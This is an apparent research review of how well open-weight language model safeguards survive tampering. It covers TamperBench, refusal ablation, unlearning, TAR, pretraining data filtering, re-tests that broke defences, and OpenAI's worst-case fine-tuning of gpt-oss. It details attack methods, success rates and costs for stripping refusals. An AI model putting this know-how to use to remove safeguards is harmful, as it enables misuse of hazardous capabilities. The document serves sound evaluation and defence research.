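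Expert time may matter most, since many people who could afford the computing power wouldn't know how to use it. Neither *TamperBench* nor the Safety Gap Toolkit measures expert time.

### What 10,000 steps might cost

Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An illustrative calculation can test this warning. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The chip speed and rental price below are round-number assumptions, not measurements from that work.

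1. Each step covers 300 million ÷ 10,000 = 30,000 tokens.
2. Running text forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, according to the standard approximation that *Risk Under Pressure* uses. Assume that the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes twice as many. Training then needs 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.24 × 10¹⁹ operations.
3. Assume that one rented AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The work takes about 31,000 seconds, or 8.6 chip-hours.
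4. Assume a price of $3 per chip-hour. The total is about $26.

So "tens of dollars" looks right for this case, but whether the run takes "minutes" depends on how many chips the attacker rents. If the work were divided perfectly, eight chips would take just over an hour and about 50 would take ten minutes. A run of 1,000 steps of the same size would take six or seven minutes on eight chips and cost under $3.

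Changing the assumptions changes the estimate, but not enough to change the conclusion for a model of this size. If the chips ran at a quarter of the assumed speed, the bill would be about $104. Under the original assumptions, the bill would be about $260 for a model with 70 billion parameters and about $1,500 for one with 405 billion, before any extra cost of coordinating the chips.

However, the calculation covers only one successful run. An attacker who needed 40 attempts to find good settings would pay about $1,000 even for the smallest model. A week of an engineer's time, at an assumed $100 an hour, would add $4,000. The attacker would also need 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly a couple of thousand books. Casper and colleagues think it's unclear whether obtaining training data would be a serious obstacle. If it isn't, a figure like 10,000 steps offers little protection against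 anyone competent, and a developer shouldn't present it as a barrier without also estimating the other costs.

### Choosing and searching the attacks

Testers choose a range of attacks that might exploit different weaknesses. The main *TamperBench* experiment used nine. Two of these attacks fine-tuned models on harmless text to imitate accidental damage. Three others fine-tuned them on harmful requests and compliant answers. Of those three, one updated all the weights, another trained a small set of added weights, and the third used a French translation. Three more attacks used jailbreak-tuning, which builds a jailbreak into the harmful training examples. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

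Dombrowski and colleagues used fine-tuning and refusal ablation. Refusal ablation identifies a pattern in the model's activations associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. It requires no training and is the kind of modification behind the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. The nine attacks in the *TamperBench* experiment don't include refusal ablation, which is a significant omission given how many people use it.

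A fine-tuning attack with badly chosen settings can fail and make the model look resistant. *TamperBench* therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, using earlier results to choose the next settings. With 21 models and eight such attacks, this comes to 6,720 trials. *TamperBench* didn't search the settings for the ninth attack because each run takes seven or eight times as much compute, so the results may understate what that attack can do.

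A tester evaluating a defence should repeat the search on the defended model, because the best settings for the original model may no longer be the best. Otherwise, a defence could look strong just because it made one particular configuration fail. *TamperBench* repeats the search, which is probably one of the most valuable features of its design.

### Why a broken model can look safe

Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it can't write a sensible answer. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, such a model would get about a quarter of the questions right, the same as random guessing, and appear to have no dangerous knowledge. The tester would conclude that the safeguard had worked, but a real attacker would discard the damaged copy and try again with gentler settings.

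A test of refusals can err in the opposite direction, because a damaged model may comply with every request but be too impaired to help. When the researchers maximised the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B without regard to its usefulness, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, fell from 59% to 18%. The model would look dangerous by its refusal rate but might be of little practical use to an attacker.

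To exclude models that tampering has made much less capable, *TamperBench* keeps only trials in which the model loses no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro accuracy. For example, a model that starts at 45% must still score at least 40.5%. *TamperBench* then selects the remaining trial with the highest harmfulness score.

Some defences damage models before anyone attacks them, as tamper attack resistance did in the unlearning experiment. In *TamperBench*, the defence lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. Part of the drop was a formatting problem, since 22% of its responses didn't include the letter the test asked for. Grading the content of the answers instead raised the score to only 24%.

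Small models can also look more resistant than they are. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, while the larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84. They refused at similar rates (12% and 10%, respectively), and the smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

A single general exam such as MMLU-Pro can miss some of this damage. When tampering cut MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores on four other tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores didn't track changes on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills. Testers worried about biological weapons should therefore measure biology skills directly.

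Dombrowski and colleagues found that a multiple-choice test missed damage caused by harmful fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73% on hazardous biology questions both before and after the fine-tuning, but the rated quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. Refusal ablation left that quality at 92%, which would give an attacker good reason to prefer it.

### Comparisons and uncertainty

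The tester needs the unmodified model as a baseline to measure what tampering changed. Testing a defence also requires running the same attacks on an undefended model, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether the defence worked or the attacks were weak. The tester can also fine-tune the model on harmless text to see whether harmful training data made any difference.

For data filtering, the ideal comparison is an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained one from scratch, with the same design and the same amount of training (550 billion tokens) as their filtered models. If the same tampering brings both models to the same level of knowledge, filtering has added no resistance to that amount of tampering. Few developers will train a large model twice just for a comparison, so this evidence will probably come mostly from small models.

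Testers should also report how much their results might vary by chance. Dombrowski and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, estimated by resampling their results 5,000 times. But they list only one trained model per configuration, so the intervals don't account for variation between fine-tuning runs. Rosati and colleagues ran each attack three times. In one comparison, a filtered model in rewritten form averaged 54.0% on questions it hadn't trained on, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points, while an unfiltered model averaged 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Three runs aren't enough to tell whether the remaining six-point gap is real.

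The 10% rule has a similar problem because it relies on a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that gets 45% right, the random choice of questions gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, while the rule allows a drop of 4.5 points. Using the same questions before and after tampering reduces the error in the comparison, but whether a borderline trial counts could still depend on chance. Choosing the highest of 40 scores also favours scores that chance has raised. A tester could check the highest-scoring attack by running it again and testing the resulting model on new questions.

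The choice of grader also affects the scores. After malicious tampering, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 when a general-purpose language model graded its answers and 0.76 when a smaller model trained for the job graded them. Most comparisons between models came out the same way under both graders, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact scores.

### What happened to 21 models

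The 21 models in the main *TamperBench* experiment came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained with defences. Each model's harmfulness score came from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a grader that scores whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are.

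Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack that met the 10% rule. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, so a developer would have little reason to choose one over another for its tamper resistance.

The most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against refusal. It produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only a small set of added weights. The other two kinds of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.79 and 0.76, and French fine-tuning also averaged 0.76. These differences are small enough that a tester with a limited budget could get close to the worst-case score by running one or two of the stronger attacks, though this holds only for the attacks in the suite.

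Post-training had no consistent effect, so a developer can't assume that more of it makes a model harder to misuse. The post-trained version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base model, and the other Qwen models generally showed the same pattern. The Llama models showed the opposite, apparently because instruction training improved their harmful answers.

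The published defences mostly failed. One based on contrastive representation learning reduced the average damage caused by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average under malicious attacks stayed at 0.85. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

A few tests also used larger models. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in their families under the same kind of attack. Two models with one or two attacks each are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no sign that larger models' refusals are harder to remove.

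A StrongREJECT score isn't a capability level, because the grader rewards answers that are detailed and convincing, which a wrong answer can be.

### The safety gap and model size

Dombrowski and colleagues come closer to measuring capability because they include accuracy in their score. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The table applies their formula to their published biology results. The last column shows the safety gap, which is the higher of the two scores after tampering minus the score with safeguards, calculated before rounding.

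| Model | With safeguards | After harmful fine-tuning | After refusal ablation | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | No usable result | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | No usable result | −0.15 |
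| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. This is right as a broad trend, but not at every step. In the Llama family, the gap peaks at 8 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model is more dangerous after tampering, but its gap is smaller because it already complied with 18% of harmful requests before it was modified. The largest Llama model might also have had a wider gap if the researchers had successfully applied refusal ablation to it. For Qwen, the gap is almost the same at 32 and 72 billion parameters.

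The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap. It already complied with 74% of the requests before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning reduced both its accuracy and how often it answered.

The gap between the scores before and after tampering is a poor measure of risk by itself, because a developer could reduce it to zero by releasing a model with no safeguards. The score after tampering is better to compare with a threshold, and it rises more steadily with model size. Larger models contain more of the relevant knowledge. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rose from 57% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest. Removing the refusals made this knowledge available without adding to it. The gap is more useful for showing how misleading a test of the released model would be. With its safeguards on, the largest Llama looked about as harmless as the smallest.

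These results cover two model families that weren't designed to resist tampering, and they depend on the proxy score described above. We can't use them to determine the size at which a model becomes dangerous.

### Problems the new suites leave open

Casper and colleagues identify several technical problems with tampering evaluations. They thought the two toolkits available when they wrote, the Safety Gap Toolkit and what appears to have been an earlier version of *TamperBench*, only partly solved these problems.

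One problem is that neither suite includes pruning, quantization, merging or distillation. Combining the two suites would be fairly easy and a clear improvement, because it would add refusal ablation to the nine *TamperBench* attacks. Adding the four missing modifications would require new work.

Newer work has made the most progress on the problem of sensitivity to settings. The Safety Gap Toolkit tunes its fine-tuning settings automatically, and *TamperBench* goes further, using 40 trials to search for the most harmful model that is still useful. Standardised results for many attacks and models could eventually show which configurations are worth running.

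It's also hard to decide which modifications represent the worst case. Both suites focus on removing refusals, so they may underestimate what an attacker could achieve by teaching the model new skills. Casper and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well beyond those advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss study considered an attacker who trained the model to be better at dangerous tasks, which is closer to what a developer needs to assess a model against a capability threshold. Such a test requires specialist data and grading for each harm, so it's much harder to turn into a standard toolkit.

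The last problem is the number of models to test. Sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find the modified versions that break their rules. *TamperBench* can run its attacks on any compatible model from a single script, which saves labour but doesn't reduce the computation needed. Its full search takes 320 fine-tuning trials per model, so testing 6,000 derivatives would take 1.92 million trials.

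Much of that work would be wasted on models that have already lost their refusals. A tester could skip the attacks on these models and measure their capabilities directly. They could also use quick checks to look for derivatives whose abilities differ noticeably from the original's, and save the more intensive tests for those. But this comparison requires knowing which original each model came from, and current methods for identifying it can't cover a site of that size or reliably trace merged or distilled models.

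## How well do safeguards survive tampering, and can the tests be trusted?

Developers build four main kinds of safeguard into a model's weights: refusal training, unlearning, training meant to withstand later modification, and filtering of the training data. Testers have repeatedly undone the first three, sometimes just by running the original test a few more times. Filtering has held up much better in language models. It has done less well in models of biological sequences, and it doesn't help if the attacker can supply the missing information.

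### Refusal training

A developer usually teaches a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then rewarding it for answers that people prefer.

O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that may explain why safeguards are so easy to undo. Fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities, and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them look as if they have changed. If this is right, an attacker only has to remove the wrapper, without teaching the model anything new, which would explain why ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

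### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. One method, LLMU, increases the model's prediction errors on hazardous text. Another, random misdirection, pushes the model's internal representation of such text towards random noise.

Before Che and colleagues found that a single fine-tuning step could restore much of the lost accuracy, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) had given a similar warning in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They put LLMU and random misdirection through 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, to compare them with their own method, TAR, the tamper attack resistance method in Che and colleagues' experiment. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the hazardous biology questions. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the accuracy removed by each method returned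 after an average attack.

| Safeguard | Hazardous biology, before attack | Hazardous biology, average after attacks | Other subjects, before attack | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% | – |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% | 77% |
| Random misdirection | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% | 86% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% | 17% |

The three safeguards look about equally good before the attacks, but afterwards only TAR seems to have worked. TAR also considerably reduced the model's knowledge of other subjects.

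### Training against simulated attacks

TAR prepares a model for tampering by attacking it during training, roughly as follows:

1. The developer applies a basic unlearning method.
2. The developer simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps.
3. They measure how uncertain the attacked model is about what comes next in hazardous text. High uncertainty means that the attack has failed.
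4. They go back to the original weights and adjust them so that the same attack would leave the model more uncertain. They also penalise any change in how the model handles ordinary text.
5. They repeat this with other simulated attacks, for 750 rounds in the main experiments.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, L₁ is low when the attacked model remains uncertain, and L₂ is low when the unattacked model still does well on ordinary text. The average is over the simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. Because L₁ depends on the weights after the attack, the developer directly optimises the model the attacker will end up with.

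The choice of L₁ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead seemed to obstruct the attack throughout.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" presented TAR as the first method to give language models strong resistance to tampering. Averaged across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards, TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points. It was also less reliable against a common form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. A version meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After tampering, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

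### What happened when others repeated the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested TAR and representation noising, another defence from the same year. The developers of representation noising had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers claimed at that point that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on 28 attacks. Both teams had claimed protection only against fine-tuning, so the re-test mostly used fine-tuning attacks.

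The smallest change was to run the same attack more than once. The original test of representation noising presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training intensities, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They also repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper. Two had reportedly failed completely, and the other had reached about 45% accuracy on the hazardous biology questions. Over five runs, each exceeded 60% at least once.

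The original numbers fell within the range of the new runs, so they weren't wrong. But an attacker can try again and keep the best result. If an attack works 30% of the time, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

Just replacing the defenders' own fine-tuning program with a widely used one, while keeping the same settings, made the attacks more consistent. Qi and colleagues also found that when TAR did work, fine-tuning tended to become unstable in the first few steps, which probably damaged the attacker's copy. This resembles the early explosion that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to design out. Once Qi and colleagues adapted an attack to this weakness, it succeeded reliably.

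Testers could recover some of the hidden knowledge without tampering. The first public TAR model for biology scored about 25% on the hazardous questions, no better than guessing, when testers used the standard format and looked only at which letter the model favoured. It scored over 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another model read its full answers.

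TAR's developers found that the text they meant the model to retain contained a lot of biology, so they released a second version. The new version no longer had the first version's weakness, but it often produced nonsense in response to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the original Llama model. It was also more willing to answer harmful requests on other subjects, complying with 32% of them on one test, up from 22%. A developer who checked only hazardous biology and general knowledge would have missed most of these problems.

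These results also change how to read Che and colleagues' comparison, in which TAR was the only method to keep accuracy below 40% under tampering. Most of their attacks lasted 16 steps, while the attacks that raised the TAR model's accuracy above 60% lasted 1,000. The two teams may have tested different copies of the model, but an attacker who can run 16 steps can easily run 1,000.

A later revision of the TAR paper, which cites the re-test, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" rather than thousands.

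### Lessons for evaluators

Qi and colleagues recommend repeating attacks with different random seeds, measuring harm in more than one way, and checking a wide range of useful abilities for damage. They also recommend designing attacks specifically for each defence.

They propose a simple check of whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model. If the knowledge is gone, training on data that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. Both defences failed this check. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the first model's ability to answer harmful questions, and fine-tuning TAR on the text it was supposed to retain largely restored its hazardous biology score. This is better evidence that the knowledge was still there than a successful attack with hazardous text, because the model may have learned something new from that text.

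Averaging results over many attacks can also hide the few that succeed. The headline figure for TAR was an average over 28 attacks, but 20 of the biology attacks were versions of the same fine-tuning approach on the same data, and only two used the method known to get past the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 26% accuracy and two raised it to 65%, the average would be under 29%. That looks safe, but an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

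A safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't withstand all tampering. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it is useful because it is so specific. A safeguard that survives only ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning could still prevent a lot of accidental damage, provided that nobody advertises it as protection against attackers.

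### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

The developers of these defences concentrated on fine-tuning because they expected attackers to use it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether attackers would need it. They applied TAR and a newer defence called SEAM to several small models. SEAM is designed to arrange a model's weights so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins its general abilities. The researchers then tried two simple, well-known attacks that required no fine-tuning.

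According to the abstract, the attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the set of harmful requests. On one set, TAR still helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model resist the attacks, but SEAM helped very little. The share of requests the model complied with rose from 5% to 26% with TAR, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 13% to 85% with only ordinary refusal training.

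The "below 10%" figure doesn't hold in every case, since the TAR model complied with 29% of the requests in one set before any attack. For that set, the paper reports two success rates for what it describes as the same full attack on TAR, 33% in one table and 77% in another. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR as a protection for refusals, where its developers had reported only a modest benefit, rather than as a way to remove hazardous knowledge.

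Still, the general finding is convincing, because it follows from how these defences work. They make it harder for an attacker to teach the model harmful behaviour through fine-tuning, but a model that learned the relevant facts in pre-training may not need fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that surviving harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance when people who run a model themselves have easier options.

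### Leaving the knowledge out

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer might do better to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their 6.9-billion-parameter models, using a two-stage filter. The first stage flagged every pre-training document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the total. In the second stage, a small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts and by another model, selected which of the flagged documents to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed everything flagged.

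Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. It took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside the filtered subject. The bigger inconvenience, as Casper and colleagues point out, is that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

The researchers attacked the filtered models by training them on about 24,000 scientific documents on the filtered topics, going through the collection twice. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid representation rerouting, had no effect on them. One kind of attack on the models' activations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models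 judged each answer separately, so it may have improved their test-taking rather than restored any biology knowledge.

The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. If that is the time for a single run, it would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, which is more than the $26 estimated earlier but still cheap. A forum essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing costs are a weak barrier, but think good training data may be the real bottleneck. The hazardous-knowledge questions and accompanying text cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Their argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort an attacker would have to put into the data for the attack to work.

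### When the attacker brings the information

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had another model write a question about each one, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could see the abstracts. Adding representation rerouting stopped them from using the text, but this protection failed when an attacker supplied the documents and also fine-tuned the model.

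How much this matters depends on the harm. A model that repeats dangerous information adds little risk if an attacker could easily find it elsewhere. The risk is greater if the model can combine scattered sources or work out what to do when an experiment fails. The open-book questions don't measure that kind of help, since each answer is in a single abstract.

### Where filtering works less well

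Filtering seems to work better for some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, which don't depend on particular facts. Other teams' models trained on data filtered for toxic content were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. Casper and colleagues add that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering out a niche topic. They consider it unclear how to handle fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also cite evidence that one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss.

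The strength of the filter also matters. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that filtering cut a model's margin over guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities. If guessing would get 25% and the unfiltered model got 55%, the filtered model would get 45%. This reduction is worthwhile but leaves most of the measured knowledge in place even before anyone tampers with the model. Filters could improve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens can work even with unreliable labels, given enough computing power in pre-training.

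The evidence is weaker for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, explains that developers rely on such filtering to prevent misuse of these models. But the study it describes, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could rapidly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, and that useful signals about dangerous properties may remain inside a filtered model. In October 2026, UK AISI similarly concluded that filtering was effective and selective for protein models, but not necessarily durable.

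One likely reason for the difference is the supply of training data. In the language-model experiment, the best hope was that attackers would struggle to collect enough good text. But many viral genomes are public and already in the form a sequence model needs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* therefore describes filtering in biological models as a way to slow or deter adversaries rather than block them.

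It's also unclear whether the good results for language models would hold at larger scales. The models in the main experiment were small and not very capable, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one got about half of the hazardous biology questions right. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from what the filter left in, or learn it faster during an attack, though it would also cost more to fine-tune. According to the forum essay, no rigorous study has yet measured how tamper resistance changes with size, so a developer of a much larger model can't assume the 10,000-step figure applies to it.

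### How a test can make a model look too safe

Most of the failures above come from weak attacks. The tester did too few runs, stopped too early, used a method that the defence was designed to block, or asked the questions in a format that the model handled badly, so the low score reflected the test more than the model.

The timing of the measurement can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model becomes harmful after 50 steps of fine-tuning, but further training damages it so badly that it writes nonsense by step 500. A tester who measures only before and after would record a safe result, but an attacker would have saved the copy from step 50. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing tamper resistance, monitors the model throughout the attack and summarises the run in one number. Peak harmfulness is worth reporting separately, because an attacker needs only one harmful copy, and a short dangerous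 period could have little effect on the summary number.

### How a test can make a model look too dangerous

A test can also assume an attacker with unrealistic resources. With unlimited data and computing power, a tester could teach hazardous biology to any model, even one that had never learned any. Every safeguard would then fail, and the result wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original cost of pre-training, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. Testers may also have better data than real attackers. If they fine-tune a model on expertly selected papers covering the same subjects as the test, they may overestimate what someone without those papers could achieve.

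Kuo and colleagues show how much a large attack budget can matter. They tried up to 96 versions of their stronger attack on each harmful request and counted a success if any version worked. This gave the 73% figure for SEAM, whereas a single version chosen at random succeeded only 4% of the time. But an attacker can try all the versions on a separate set of requests and pick the best. The best single version chosen this way succeeded 58% of the time, and the best ten together reached 70%. In this case, the large search gave a success rate only a little higher than a sensible attacker could achieve.

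A high score may also have little to do with real harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would get 46% of the hazardous biology questions right, so a model that knows no biology could score far above the 25% expected from guessing. This makes the 45% from the first TAR model harder to interpret, though not the scores above 60% that followed fine-tuning. To reduce the problem, the researchers discarded questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone.

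The researchers found a similar problem when they tried to strengthen filtering by training models on false information about biological threats. If done correctly, this training can't teach a model true facts, yet it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the test. A tester who took the scores at face value would have concluded that the false documents made the models more dangerous.

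### Building a safeguard for the test

A developer who knows exactly which attacks a tester will run can prepare for only those attacks. They could train the model against the listed attacks, make fine-tuning unstable at the listed settings, or stop the model from answering A to D on hazardous multiple-choice questions while leaving it able to explain the answers in full. Each of these would improve the score but do little to stop an attacker who changed the method, the settings or the format.

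A developer acting in good faith can still release a safeguard that passed a published test only by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a safeguard, none of which works, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The developer then releases a version that passed, believing it's the best one.

Researchers acting in good faith can also end up fitting a defence to its tests. Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of their test attacks early, then added others that broke intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but the final version had passed a test that helped to shape it. Similarly, after Kuo and colleagues broke the existing defences, they trained models against one of their own attacks and cut success rates by 10–20%. This is progress against a known attack, but it is little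 evidence that the models would resist a new one.

One response is to keep some attacks secret, as UK AISI did with the prompt attack it contributed to Che and colleagues' study. But researchers also want standard tests, so that they can compare models and check each other's work, and standard tests are the easiest to prepare for. Testers can get some of the benefits of both by running a fixed public set of attacks for comparison, then giving a skilled team time to study the particular safeguard and try to break it. This second step is expensive, and its result depends on who does it. But Qi and colleagues show what happens without it by pointing to a decade of research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), in which slightly adapted attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences.

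## Which developers test for tampering before release, and what have they found?

At least two developers, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, have tampered with their own open-weight models before release and published their conclusions. Both judged that the modified models added little to the danger from models people could already download, and both released the weights. OpenAI described its tests in much more detail, which gives outsiders more of its reasoning to check and criticise.

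### The attacker OpenAI simulated

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its researchers modified a near-final copy of the larger model to see how dangerous they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attacker they had in mind as having technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can collect specialist data on dangerous subjects but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

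That is a large computing budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6.3 million at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. An attacker with $1 million could buy about 16% of that computing, and one with $7 million could buy all of it, so these attackers mainly lack expertise. TAR's developers left such rich attackers out of their tests, but OpenAI had good reason to include them, because a low score after tampering is more reassuring when the simulated attacker is stronger.

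The researchers trained one version of the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also trained two specialised versions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework tracks a third category, AI self-improvement, but the researchers didn't train a version for it. They thought the model was far from the threshold and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

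### The biology results

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because a browser had substantially improved the scores of earlier OpenAI models. They added biology data from public and internal sources. They also made a synthetic set of laboratory protocols with errors inserted by o3, a closed OpenAI model, because early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

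They then compared the modified model with experts on four main tests. The table combines results from the paper and the model card. The paper's scores are for the near-final copy and the card's are for the release version, so they differ slightly.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
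| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that experts rarely write down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix the error in a published laboratory protocol | 54% | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix the error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% | Below the experts |

Refusals can badly distort a score. In the first test, the released model scored about 0% because it refused every question, while the modified version beat the experts.

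The model did worst on the two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. These tests matter a lot, because someone without training would presumably need the most help when an experiment went wrong. The model fell short even after the researchers trained it on protocols with planted errors, an obvious next step for an attacker. Its low scores are therefore better evidence of a real limit than they would have been without that training.

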